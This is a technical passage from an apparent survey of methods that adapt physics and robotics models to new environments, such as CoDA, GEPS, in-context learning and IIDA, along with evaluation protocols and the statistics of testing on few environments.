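C describes the motion that all environments share, and each Dⱼ describes the response to one physical parameter, such as viscosity. The multipliers rⱼ are the rescaled values of those parameters. PDE-JEPA is given these values instead of fitting them, so its task is easier than that of GEPS or CoDA, where the parameters are hidden. For parameter values outside the training range, Tan and colleagues report errors 51.4% lower on average than those of the previous best methods. Keeping the parameters' effects separate and linear probably helps here, because many physical equations have that form and nothing constrains a general network to follow it outside the training range.

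Their comparison also includes GEPS and an FNO on nine systems, within the training range. GEPS had lower errors on six, and the FNO had lower errors on three: a fluid benchmark, heat diffusion and advection (a current carrying a quantity along). On the fluid benchmark, the FNO's error was 0.021 and that of GEPS was 0.103. A learned context therefore doesn't always improve on a well-chosen architecture, even for the kind of problem GEPS was designed to solve.

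## Adapting by reading examples, without changing weights

CoDA, GEPS and their successors all fit some parameters to each new environment. A network can also adapt with every weight fixed, if its input includes examples from the new environment. This is in-context learning, best known from language models, which can continue a pattern after a few examples in a prompt. Training such a network resembles pooled training, with one set of weights, one average loss and no inner loop. It uses the environment labels only to group examples into sequences.

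### What training on sequences aims at

To build a training sequence, draw an environment with hidden parameter θ, then draw n labelled examples and one further pair (x, y) from it. Call the n examples S. The network f receives S and x and predicts y, and training minimises the average squared error over many such sequences:

minimise E[ (y − f(S, x))² ].

The sequences are independent draws from one distribution, so this is ordinary ERM with a whole sequence as a single example. For squared error, the best prediction is the expected label given the input, E[ y | S, x ]. Given θ, the examples in S add nothing about y, so the expectation can be split by θ:

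f*(S, x) = ∫ E[ y | x, θ ] · p(θ | S) dθ, where p(θ | S) ∝ p(θ) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ).

The optimal prediction is the average of the predictions for each possible value of the hidden parameter θ, weighted by how probable that value is given the examples. This is Bayesian inference about θ, although θ does not appear in the training loss. This version assumes that inputs have the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise, the inputs are also evidence about θ.

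In the toy problem, with normally distributed slopes and noise, the formula gives f* = wx with w = 2 + n/(n + 0.25) · (z̄ − 2). This is the same shrunken slope that the penalised fit produced. A perfectly trained network would compute it from the examples without fitting anything.

The result depends on all the examples in a sequence coming from the same environment. If each came from a different random environment, S would carry no information about the final pair's slope, and the best prediction would be the pooled one, 2x.

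It also depends on which environments appear in training. Suppose every training slope is either 1 or 3, equally often. The optimum is then

w = 2 + tanh(4n(z̄ − 2)).

After one example that suggests a slope of 2.5, this predictor uses 2.96 instead of 2.4, because 3 is the more likely of the two possible slopes. This improves predictions in the old environments, but in a new environment with a slope of 5, w would never exceed 3, however many examples the network received.

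### The number of tasks needed to stop memorising

Any real training set has finitely many environments, so the predictor with the lowest training loss treats them as the only ones that exist. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn this predictor. Each environment (a "task" in this literature) was a linear regression problem with eight hidden coefficients. The researchers drew the coefficients for a fixed number of tasks from a normal distribution, then trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 noisy examples, with each sequence coming from a single task.

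They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor takes a weighted average of the training tasks' coefficients, as in the formula above. The generalising predictor is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), which is optimal when new tasks come from the full normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions approached ridge regression. But the memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression as tasks are added, so this didn't show that the transformer had stopped memorising. Raventós and colleagues therefore kept the number of tasks fixed and increased the number of sequences from each. If a network is learning to memorise the tasks, the extra sequences should move its predictions away from ridge regression.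 This happened with 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks (1,024 to 16,384). From 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768), more sequences moved the predictions closer to ridge regression. At 2¹⁵ tasks, even the shortest training runs included about 3,900 sequences from each task.

Above the threshold, the transformer does well on new tasks because it fails to minimise its training loss; the memorising predictor's would be lower. Too little training doesn't seem to explain this failure, because the threshold didn't move when Raventós and colleagues trained smaller transformers for four times as long. An inability to tell similar tasks apart doesn't seem to fully explain it either. When the researchers blurred the memorising predictor's tasks by the amount that worked best on new tasks, the predictor was still less accurate on new tasks than the transformer.

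The threshold depends on the setup. It roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. For a smaller transformer it was only about 2¹¹ to 2¹² tasks, presumably because a smaller network has less room to memorise. Penalising large weights also lowered the threshold, but made the model somewhat less accurate.

### Longer training can bring memorisation back

Networks that generalise to new tasks may stop doing so with further training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on linear regression, classification and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. At intermediate numbers of training tasks, the networks first behaved like a predictor that generalises to new tasks, then like one that memorises the training tasks. The researchers argue that networks learn the generalising predictor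 first because it is simpler, then switch because the memorising one fits the training tasks better and fit counts for more as training continues. A formula based on this trade-off between simplicity and fit, with three fitted constants, closely predicted the networks' outputs, including under conditions not used to fit it. The time before the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

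In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) suggest that not every network eventually memorises. They trained networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from K random Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before, and found two thresholds for K. Below the lower threshold, the network memorised without ever learning the best general method, because its memorising circuit formed first. Between the two, it generalised and later memorised. Above the upper threshold, it appears to generalise indefinitely, because it can't store that many chains.

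The evidence for the upper threshold, K₂, is partly an extrapolation from the time before memorisation, which grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)² and so would become infinite at K = K₂. Much longer runs above K₂ could show whether memorisation never returns. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern mathematically. The loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. The training loss falls in both cases, so detecting the rise requires held-out environments.

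Memorising is sometimes desirable. Gibson and colleagues note that recognising a known chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unfamiliar one. A network that will only be used in its training environments should memorise them.

### Environments outside the training range

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the space of tasks training has to cover. Each task was a linear regression with ten coefficients, scaled so that the task was a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed direction, and tested on all directions, including those nearly opposite to it.

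When the maximum training angle was below about 120°, the transformers were accurate only on tasks similar to the training tasks. Above that threshold, they were about equally accurate in every direction. With noisy labels, the threshold rose to about 135°. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks could not have extrapolated this way, for the same reason that the two-slope predictor never goes above 3. As in the earlier experiment, the transformers extrapolated because they had not learned the optimal predictor.

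These training regions cover more of the space than their angles suggest. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given one, and more than 99% lie within 135°. Coverage alone can't explain the threshold, which stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where that angle covers only 75% of directions. But in ten dimensions the network was generalising to a small remaining part of the space, and every task in that space was linear. Goddard and colleagues also cite studies in which transformers failed when the distribution of inputs changed, or when the new coefficients were orthogonal to all those in training.

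The one advantage of training on a narrower region was that transformers given few examples were more accurate within that region than ordinary least squares, which makes no assumption about which coefficients are likely.

Transformers may use separate mechanisms for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that small transformers represented familiar tasks as weighted averages of directions learned in training, consistent with the Bayesian formula. Representations of tasks outside the training distribution lay in directions nearly perpendicular to these. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) constructs a task that has zero probability in training and proves that a transformer trained on diverse tasks can still have negligible error on it.

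### Unlabelled inputs as context

In domain generalisation, the network gets no labels from the new environment, but the same training scheme works with inputs alone. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues call their version in-context risk minimisation (ICRM) in *Context is Environment* (2023). During training, the network receives a sequence of inputs from one environment and predicts each input's label from that input and the ones before it. At test time, inputs from the new environment arrive one at a time, and the network uses each one as context for those that follow.

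The same derivation applies, except that the probability of θ now depends only on the inputs. The optimum is the pooled predictor when there is no context, and approaches the best predictor for the current environment when the context is long, provided that the inputs are enough to identify the environment. In the toy problem the inputs contain no information about the environment, so the slope would stay at 2.

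Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on new environments in four image datasets. As a check, they also trained a version on sequences that mixed all the training environments. The table gives average accuracy (%).

| Dataset | Environments | Pooled training | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 inputs | Mixed sequences, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Writers | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
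| Rotated MNIST | Angles | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour detection) | Hospitals | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | Types of image damage | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

The handwriting results fit the theory well. Without context, ICRM did about as well as pooled training. With only 25 other images by the same writer, it reached 87.2% accuracy, and its accuracy for the worst-performing writer rose from 59.8% to 69.3%. Mixing the sequences removed most of the gain. A writer's other characters presumably help identify ambiguous ones, such as a stroke that could be a 1 or an l.

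On Camelyon17 and Tiny ImageNet-C, ICRM beat pooled training by a wide margin even without context. Adding context raised accuracy by less than a point or lowered it, and mixed sequences worked equally well, so the advantage didn't come from adapting. In theory, ICRM without context should match the pooled predictor, so the 23-point gap on Camelyon17 must come from something else about the training. The transformer alone doesn't explain it, since the same architecture trained without context scored 50.1%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features. Whatever the cause, these two results provide little evidence about the value of knowing the environment.

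### Robots that infer friction and mass

Roboticists have used the same idea for longer. They often train a controller by domain randomisation, which varies friction, masses and other physical quantities at random in simulation so that the real world looks like one more variation. In its simplest form, this is pooled training. The controller has to choose actions that work tolerably at any friction, which tends to make it overcautious.

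A controller with access to its recent experience can do better, because how an object just moved is evidence about its mass and friction. Some systems give the policy a recurrent network, which carries memory from one moment to the next. Others train an encoder to describe the environment from recent experience, often with help from the simulator's true parameter values.

Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto (2022), in *Context is Everything*, removed the need for those values. In their method, IIDA (implicit identification for dynamics adaptation), an encoder compresses a few transitions from one environment into eight numbers. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the resulting state. A second network predicts the next state from these numbers and the current state and action, and the prediction error trains both networks together. The eight numbers resemble CoDA's context vector, but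 the encoder computes them directly, whereas CoDA fits its vector by gradient descent.

The table gives mean squared errors in simulated environments with unseen parameter values. The scale differs between rows.

| Simulated system | Domain randomisation | True parameters supplied | IIDA, best of three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puck | 18.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Pushed box | 11.8 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
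| Hopper | 5.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Swimmer | 45.5 | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| Humanoid | 8.6 | 7.3 | 2.3 |

Choosing the best encoder for each row makes IIDA's results look better, since no single encoder won throughout. Even allowing for this, it is odd that IIDA beat a model given the true parameters on four of the five systems, because this could not happen with ideal predictors. A likely reason is that the test values came from ranges that the experimenters had left out of training, and a network can easily misjudge the effect of a friction value it has never seen. Two environments with different parameters may still behave alike, and an encoder that works from behaviour can use that similarity.

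Evans and colleagues also had a real robot arm slide household objects to targets beyond its reach. After training on 27 objects, the robot received four example slides for each of ten new ones. With IIDA, it got the object within 5 cm of the target in 53.7% to 57.1% of attempts, depending on the encoder, compared with 42.6% for domain randomisation, which does not adapt. A method related to MAML that updated its weights on the same four slides succeeded in only 20.8% of attempts, so fitting that many weights to so few examples was worse than not adapting.

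The targets were places where each object had stopped in earlier recorded slides. If the four example slides were among these, then for about a fifth of the targets IIDA's examples already included an action that worked. Prediction errors, measured separately on recorded slides of new objects, suggest that IIDA's advantage is real but moderate. They averaged about 6 cm for IIDA and 7.9 cm for domain randomisation.

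### Swapping in the wrong examples

A network can predict well in new environments without using its context, because what it learned about environments in general may be enough. A direct test is to replace the examples with ones from the wrong environment. In the toy problem, the ideal predictor has an error of 0.30 after five correct examples, 1.25 after none, and 2.20 after five from another environment, because those pull its estimate strongly towards an irrelevant slope. Wrong examples should therefore raise the error of a network that relies on its context, but not of one that doesn't use it.

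Li, Zahr and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure*, ran this test on transformers that correct coarse simulations, which take little compute. An environment is an equation with particular parameter values, which they call an operator. The network receives up to five demonstrations, each pairing a coarse solution with an accurate one, and then a new coarse solution to correct. The table gives average relative errors for operators not used in training.

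| System | Coarse solution, uncorrected | One demonstration | Five demonstrations | Five from the wrong operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation laws | 39.33% | 3.88% | 3.66% | 11.52% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (a chaotic system) | 29.23% | 9.37% | 4.39% | 52.10% |
| Korteweg–de Vries (water waves) | 20.18% | 3.37% | 3.33% | 3.88% |
| Ice sheet | 30.62% | Not reported | 1.15% | 1.49% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the network uses operator-specific information in all four systems. But the size of the effect varies so much that the four systems hardly support the same conclusion. For the water waves, wrong demonstrations barely mattered, so nearly all of the correction must be common to every operator. The ice-sheet result is similar. Success depends heavily on the demonstrations only in the first two systems.

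The large effect for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is also hard to interpret. The correct demonstrations came from the same simulation run as the query, at other moments within a short period. Replacing them removed both information about the operator and accurate snapshots of the run that the network was correcting. The network could have interpolated between those snapshots without inferring anything about the equation. Demonstrations from a different run of the same operator would separate the two explanations. The results for the conservation laws are the easiest to interpret, because the demonstrations and the query had different starting conditions. One demonstration was almost as good as five, which suggests that one is usually enough to identify the operator.

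The networks also worked with parameters slightly outside the training range, which is an easier test than entirely new types of equation. For the conservation laws, the error rose from 3.66% to 4.39% when one parameter was up to 10% above or below its range.

### What reading costs compared with fitting

Reading examples avoids gradient descent in the new environment, but the model has more to learn in training. CoDA is designed so that environments differ along a few directions in weight space, and it learned those directions from nine predator–prey ecosystems. A sequence model must also learn how to infer the hidden parameter, which may take many more environments. The tens of thousands of tasks in the regression experiments are probably not typical, since Evans and colleagues used 27 objects and Li and colleagues trained on 70 ice-sheet operators. In the comparison between GEPS and pooled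 networks, four environments were too few for the pooled networks to make equally good use of a longer history.

A transformer that adapts by reading examples also has to process them along with each new input, unless it stores intermediate results. Fitting a context takes some gradient steps once, after which each prediction takes the usual amount of computation. In Li and colleagues' conservation-law model, going from one demonstration to five lengthens the input from 5 rows to 17. Because the network compares every row with every other, the number of comparisons rises from 25 to 289. None of these studies compared the total computation used for reading and fitting.

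Hartmann and Azaria (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Using Model Parameters*, also note that recurrent networks tend to lose early events, so a controller may lose the one event that identified its environment. Their alternative, RAMP, trains a separate network to predict how the environment behaves and selects the few weights whose gradients differ most between environments. In a new environment, it refits only those weights and passes their values to the controller as context. The refitting can use a history of any length. On a version of Finn and colleagues' sine-wave problem, refitting 10 of 1,761 weights gave an error of 0.021, compared with 0.037 for MAML and 1.9 for a single network trained on pooled data. But several settings of the ten weights can describe the same environment equally well, so the controller had to train on many versions of each context.

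Fitting also leaves more options when the first attempt falls short. For example, fitting more of the parameters helped GEPS on the turbulent fluid. With fixed weights, the only remedy is to supply more or better examples, which may take a lot of computation to produce. In Li and colleagues' method, each example requires a run of the accurate solver that the network is meant to replace.

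## How fast adaptation is measured

The speed of adaptation to a new environment can be measured by the number of examples, update steps or fitted parameters it needs, or by its computing time. Many comparisons use only one of these measures, and the choice can change how the methods rank.

### Examples, steps, parameters and seconds

The number of examples matters most when data from the new environment are hard to collect, such as when a robot must slide an unfamiliar object several times. But an "example" can be anything from one labelled pair to a long recording. In the predator–prey experiments, one trajectory contains about 20 recorded states of two populations, so CoDA fits the two entries of its context vector to about 40 numbers.

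Counting update steps is of little use for comparing methods unless each method's learning rate is tuned separately. Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues report that GEPS adapted to new versions of Burgers' equation in fewer than 100 steps, while CoDA needed 500 at the same learning rate. Using the same learning rate doesn't make this comparison fair. CoDA's weights are w₀ + Vc, so multiplying V by ten and dividing c by ten leaves the model unchanged. But the experiments used Adam, which moves each entry of c by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient, so the rescaled model would move about ten times as far through weight space per step.

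Fitting few parameters doesn't always save time. CoDA updates only two context entries, but it still has to run the whole network and compute gradients through it. Blanke and Lelarge measured training and adaptation times separately for five methods. Two of these haven't been introduced yet: ANIL, a version of MAML that adapts only the last layer, and R2-D2, which fits the last layer with a ridge regression formula. The table gives each method's times as multiples of CAMEL's, and its error in predicting the electric potential around three charges from five measurements.

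| Method | Error | Training time | Adaptation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.16 | 30 | 10 |
| ANIL | 0.00092 | 10 | 3 |
| CoDA | 0.082 | 2 | 8 |
| R2-D2 | 0.00012 | 20 | 1 |
| CAMEL | 0.00010 | 1 | 1 |

CoDA trained five times as fast as ANIL but took more than twice as long to adapt. ANIL would be faster overall for someone who trains once and adapts thousands of times, and CoDA for someone who retrains often. Some applications also limit how long adaptation can take. The controller of one test system, a simulated wheeled robot, runs 200 times a second, which leaves five milliseconds per cycle. ANIL and CoDA adapt by gradient descent, which was too slow for this, while CAMEL's least-squares fit was fast enough.

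The most accurate method can also differ from the fastest. *Zebra* (2024) describes a transformer that reads a trajectory from a new environment and generates a forecast piece by piece, without changing any weights. In a faster version, the transformer only summarises the environment, and a second network makes the forecast. The table gives relative errors and the average time to adapt and make one forecast.

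| Method | Error, advection | Time, advection | Error, swirling fluid | Time, swirling fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDA | 0.0069 | 31 s | 0.678 | 28 s |
| Zebra | 0.0079 | 3 s | 0.119 | 21 s |
| Zebra, faster version | 0.0072 | 0.10 s | 0.087 | 0.14 s |

On advection, CoDA was slightly more accurate and by far the slowest. But CoDA fits its context only once per environment, whereas Zebra generates every forecast from scratch. If fitting accounts for nearly all of CoDA's 31 seconds, CoDA would take less total time than the original Zebra after about eleven forecasts in the same environment. It would probably never take less total time than the faster version of Zebra.

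Reported adaptation times usually leave out training, which can be reasonable if the paper makes this clear. The times in *Chebyshev-Augmented One-Shot Transfer Learning for PINNs on Nonlinear Differential Equations* (2026), for example, cover the work for each new equation but not the training or a matrix inversion that the method performs only once. Whether training saves time overall depends on how many new environments there are. *Newton-PINet* (2026) reports that a trained network adapted to a new version of Burgers' equation in 0.035 seconds, compared with about 23 seconds for a standard solver. At that rate, the network makes up for each hour of training after about 157 new equations. For a single equation, *Meta-Learned Basis Adaptation for Parametric Linear PDEs* (2026) found that training a small network from scratch can take less computation than training one on a whole family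 of equations.

### A protocol for testing adaptation

A sound test starts by splitting the data by environment, so that no test environment appears in training. A random split of trajectories would put the same environments in both the training and test sets, and so would measure ordinary i.i.d. generalisation.

Each test environment then needs two separate sets of data, one for adapting and one for scoring. *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (2026) defines the problem with a context dataset and a query dataset for every system. Scoring on the adaptation data would understate the error. In the toy problem, after one labelled pair, the best learner has an expected error of 0.45 on new pairs but 0.05 on the pair it has just fitted. An expected error of 0.05 is impossible on new data because the noise variance is 0.25.

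Adaptation has its own settings, such as the step size, the number of steps and the strength of any penalty. Choosing them on the test environments would leak information, as the oracle rule in DomainBed does. The alternative is to set aside some training environments, adapt to each using some of its examples, and keep the settings that give the lowest error on the remaining examples.

The rehearsal should use as many examples per environment as the real test. Suppose the noise in the toy problem has a variance of 4. The learner should then move its slope 71% of the way to the examples' average after ten examples, but only 20% after one. A learner that tuned its step on ten examples and then received only one would have an excess error of 2.1, about twice that of a learner that did not adapt.

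Finally, the experimenter should fix the budget of examples and steps in advance. Stopping each run when its test error is lowest uses the test labels to choose the number of steps. *PDEInvBench* (Goel, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) allows 50 gradient steps for every adaptation. Reporting errors at several budgets is more informative, because a method that leads after one step or one example may fall behind later.

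### Baselines for an adaptation score

An error of 0.45 after one example is hard to interpret without baselines. Four are useful: the model without adaptation, the same model with all its weights fine-tuned, a model trained from scratch on the adaptation set, and a model given the true hidden parameter. The table shows them for the toy problem with one labelled pair. Full fine-tuning and training from scratch give the same result here because the model has only one number to fit.

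| Learner | Error, noise variance 0.25 | Error, noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.25 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned or trained from scratch | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| Adapted with the best penalty | 0.45 | 4.8 |
| Given the true slope | 0.25 | 4.0 |

With little noise, adaptation closes 80% of the gap between no adaptation and the true slope, but training from scratch closes 75% of it, so the other environments contributed very little. With more noise, adaptation closes only 20% of the gap, but training from scratch is much worse than no adaptation. The 20% result is therefore better evidence than the 80% result that training on many environments helped.

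Comparing a special adaptation method with fine-tuning all the weights shows whether the method adds anything to a good starting point. *Single-condition neural solvers encode transferable response spaces for parametric differential equations* (2026) trains a network on one version of an equation, then solves new versions by fitting the coefficients of a fixed set of functions derived from that network. Fine-tuning the whole network from the same starting point showed that the starting point alone could not explain the method's speed. The Chebyshev paper uses a narrower control, which keeps the same learned features but fits the last layer by gradient descent instead of a formula, so any difference in time comes from the fitting procedure.

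A model given the true parameters shows roughly how much adaptation could improve predictions. CAMEL's fitted contexts are approximately linear in the physical parameters for small variations in those parameters, so Blanke and Lelarge could also calculate a context directly from known parameters. For a capacitor with slightly misaligned plates, this seemed to work as well as fitting the context to a few measurements. But robotics experiments by Evans and colleagues showed that the performance of a trained model given the true parameters is not a strict upper limit.

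Liu and colleagues use "oracle" in another sense, for a model that is given information about which training trajectories share an environment but still has to adapt to new environments from examples.

### CoDA's evaluation

Kirchmeyer and colleagues followed much of this protocol when they tested CoDA. Each new environment had one trajectory for adaptation and 32 others for testing, and the models had to forecast each test trajectory from its starting state alone. All methods used the same underlying network. The table gives mean squared errors in training environments ("seen") and new ones for two of the four systems. Meta-SGD is a version of MAML that learns a separate step size for each weight.

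| Method | Predators and prey, seen (×10⁻⁵) | Predators and prey, new (×10⁻⁵) | Gray–Scott, seen (×10⁻³) | Gray–Scott, new (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 60.3 | 3,150 | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| ANIL | 381 | 4,570 | 5.01 | 3.95 |
| Meta-SGD | 32.7 | 7,220 | 2.85 | 2.68 |
| LEADS | 3.70 | 47.6 | 2.90 | 1.36 |
| CAVIA, rescaled features | 4.38 | 8.41 | 2.81 | 1.43 |
| CAVIA, extra inputs | 2.43 | 6.26 | 2.67 | 1.62 |
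| CoDA, ordinary penalty | 1.52 | 1.82 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| CoDA, sparse penalty | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

On the predator–prey system, ranking the methods only by their errors in the training ecosystems would be misleading. Meta-SGD's error was about half of MAML's in those ecosystems but more than twice MAML's in new ones. Meta-SGD's error rose 221-fold from the training ecosystems to the new ones, while CoDA's hardly changed.

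In the Gray–Scott columns, every method had a lower error in the new environments than in the training ones, although Kirchmeyer and colleagues write that every baseline did worse in new environments on all the datasets. Each Gray–Scott training environment supplied one trajectory, as did each new environment, so the models had no data advantage in the training environments. The training environments were also at the corners of the parameter range, while the new ones were inside it and may have been easier to predict. The difference between the two errors therefore depends on both the error added by adapting and the difficulty of the environments. Fitting a separate model to plentiful data from each environment would help measure that difficulty.

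The new environments were inside the training range in three of the four systems, assuming that one Gray–Scott rate in the paper is a misprint and should be ten times smaller. Only the predator–prey test included environments outside the range.

For that system, Kirchmeyer and colleagues also varied the number of adaptation trajectories. The errors below are again in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Method | 1 trajectory | 5 trajectories | 10 trajectories |
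|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 3,150 | 239 | 173 |
| LEADS | 47.6 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| CoDA, sparse penalty | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.20 |

MAML improved most, but its error after ten trajectories was still about 140 times CoDA's error after one. CoDA's error barely changed with more trajectories, which suggests that about 40 numbers are enough to determine a context with two entries. MAML used the same numbers to adjust every weight, and Kirchmeyer and colleagues attribute its poor results to overfitting.

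The sharp fall in MAML's error with more data fits that explanation, but MAML was also at a disadvantage because the researchers, to save time, allowed it only one gradient step in both training and adaptation. The methods therefore had the same number of examples but different numbers of steps. A table of errors by number of steps would show whether more steps would have reduced the error that remained after ten trajectories or made the overfitting worse.

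The test on 2,601 ecosystems is more thorough than the one on four ecosystems in the main table. It covers a 51 × 51 grid in which β and δ each range from 0.25 to 1.25, while the training values ranged from 0.5 to 1. CoDA's forecast error was very low inside the square spanned by the training environments, stayed low just outside it, and rose further out.

Kirchmeyer and colleagues also used the fitted contexts to estimate the true β and δ. The average error was 0.15% inside the square, 0.73% outside it and 0.59% overall. The overall figure is close to the outside one because three-quarters of the grid lies outside the square, and a smaller grid would have given a lower average. Plotting error against distance from the training environments avoids this dependence on grid size.

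### What recent protocols have changed

Some newer studies test on many more environments. The June 2025 version of *Zebra* tests on 12 new environments for each one-dimensional system and 120 for each two-dimensional one, with ten trajectories per environment. *ENMA* (2025), which also adapts by taking a trajectory as input, generates its data in groups of ten trajectories with the same physical parameters, so its 1,200 test trajectories come from about 120 environments.

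*ENMA* also reports in-range and out-of-range results separately, and the models sometimes rank differently in the two. For waves with varying speed and damping, the ENMA model had a lower error than Zebra in range (0.154 compared with 0.169) but a higher error out of range (0.502 compared with 0.352).

Goel and colleagues divide new environments more finely. Their models infer a system's physical parameter from its behaviour and can then adapt without labels by checking how well the inferred value satisfies the known equation. For systems that change over time, one test set uses new parameter values from the training range. Another uses the middle 16% of values, which training leaves out, and a third uses the lowest and highest 10%. The middle set is useful because a value can be in range and still be far from any training environment. Adapting had little effect on two fluid systems but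 reduced errors by 10% to 100% on a reaction–diffusion system, and it generally helped more at the extremes.

Evaluations can also include entirely new kinds of task. *METTA* (2026) trains simulated robot arms on the Meta-World benchmark and reports success on new versions of familiar tasks separately from success on task families left out of training. A new family can differ from the old ones in more than the values of a few parameters, so the second test requires more than extrapolating a hidden parameter.

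Differences in protocol also make results hard to compare across papers. On the predator–prey system, CoDA with the sparse penalty had an error of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ in its original test and 5.85 × 10⁻⁵ in the tests by Liu and colleagues, even when it was given the true training labels. The later tests gave CoDA more data, with several adaptation trajectories per environment instead of one, but used different new ecosystems. The two errors therefore shouldn't appear in the same ranking, though the gap between them doesn't show that either result is wrong.

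### Environments as the unit of uncertainty

A test with four new environments and 32 trajectories from each produces 128 errors, but they are not 128 independent pieces of evidence about how a method does in new environments. Suppose the method's average error varies between environments with a standard deviation of σ_b, and individual trajectories vary around their environment's average with a standard deviation of σ_w. With k environments and n trajectories from each, the standard error of the overall average is

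√( σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(kn) ).

If σ_b is 0.5 and σ_w is 1, the standard error for four environments with 32 trajectories each is √(0.0625 + 0.0078) = 0.27. Treating the trajectories as independent gives √(1.25/128) = 0.10. Even with unlimited trajectories from the same four environments, the standard error would not fall below 0.25. The table uses the same values of σ_b and σ_w for the test designs of three papers.

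| Design | Environments × trajectories | Standard error | If trajectories were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 × 32 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Kirchmeyer and colleagues, main test | 4 × 32 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| *Zebra*, one-dimensional systems | 12 × 10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| *Zebra*, two-dimensional systems | 120 × 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The 12 × 10 design uses fewer trajectories than the 4 × 32 design but gives a more precise average. With very few environments, the spread between them is also hard to estimate. If the environment averages are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2 standard errors on either side of the average when there are many environments, about 3.2 with four, and about 12.7 with two.

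These calculations assume that the test environments are drawn at random from a distribution. Kirchmeyer and colleagues chose theirs by hand, so the calculations only illustrate how little one can infer about other environments from four. Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't solve this, because every run uses the same environments.

The adaptation set is another source of shared error. All 32 forecasts in an environment depend on the context that the model fitted to one trajectory, so an unrepresentative trajectory may make them all worse. Repeating the adaptation with other trajectories from the same environment would show how much of the variation between environments comes from the choice of trajectory.

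Image benchmarks have a similar problem on a larger scale. As Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, researchers usually build hundreds of small classification tasks by drawing repeatedly from the same images, then calculate confidence intervals as if the tasks were independent. In one example, 600 tasks of 100 images each come from a test set of 840 textures, so each image appears about 71 times on average. The usual method gave one classifier an accuracy of 79.6% ± 0.5. Without reusing images, the test set provides at most eight tasks, and its accuracy was 84.0% ± 4.5.

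Comparing two methods on the same tasks can recover some of the lost precision, since a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods' accuracies on tasks made from traffic signs. If the two accuracies have equal variance, pairing them makes the confidence interval for their difference about 43% narrower. The equivalent for physical systems is to give both methods the same adaptation trajectories and subtract one method's average error from the other's in each environment. The standard error is then calculated from these differences, one per environment.

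## How multi-environment training fails

Training on several environments helps in a new one only if the model has learned how environments differ and the new one differs in the same way. Either condition can fail even when the training loss is very low. The new environment may lie outside the training range, the model may not use the adaptation set, or the set may contain no useful information. The environment labels may also be wrong. Even without these problems, the strategy that succeeds in every training environment may not be the one the developer wanted.

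### Just beyond the training range

In one test of PDE-JEPA, Tan and colleagues forecast damped waves on a two-dimensional surface. Training covered wave speeds from 100 to 500 and damping from 0 to 50. The out-of-range test went a little further, with speeds from 500 to 550 and damping from 50 to 60. The table gives relative errors for some of the solvers.

| Solver | Error in range | Error out of range |
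|---|---|---|
| GEPS | 0.514 | 1.005 |
| ENMA | 0.529 | 1.151 |
| Zebra | 0.207 | 0.680 |
| UniSolver | 0.401 | 1.003 |
| Poseidon | 0.421 | 1.511 |
| PDE-JEPA | 0.114 | 0.157 |

Predicting zero everywhere would give a relative error of 100%, so four of these solvers did no better than that. Two solvers not shown also exceeded 100%, and two more diverged. GEPS and ENMA adapt to the new environment from data. UniSolver instead takes the equation's parameters as input, so errors in estimating them can't explain its failure.

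A small error in speed can ruin a wave forecast. If two otherwise identical waves are out of step by a fraction f of a cycle, the relative error is 2 sin(πf), which reaches 100% at a sixth of a cycle. A model that treats a speed of 550 as 500, the highest speed in its training data, falls a sixth of a cycle behind in less than two cycles. The two-slope predictor in the toy problem had the same limitation, since its slope could never exceed 3.

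The exact figures call for some caution because several solvers already had errors of 40% to 50% inside the range, and ENMA had much lower errors on similar waves in the paper that introduced it. Tan and colleagues may have used a harder version of the test or tuned the competing solvers less well. But ENMA's error at least doubled outside the range in both papers.

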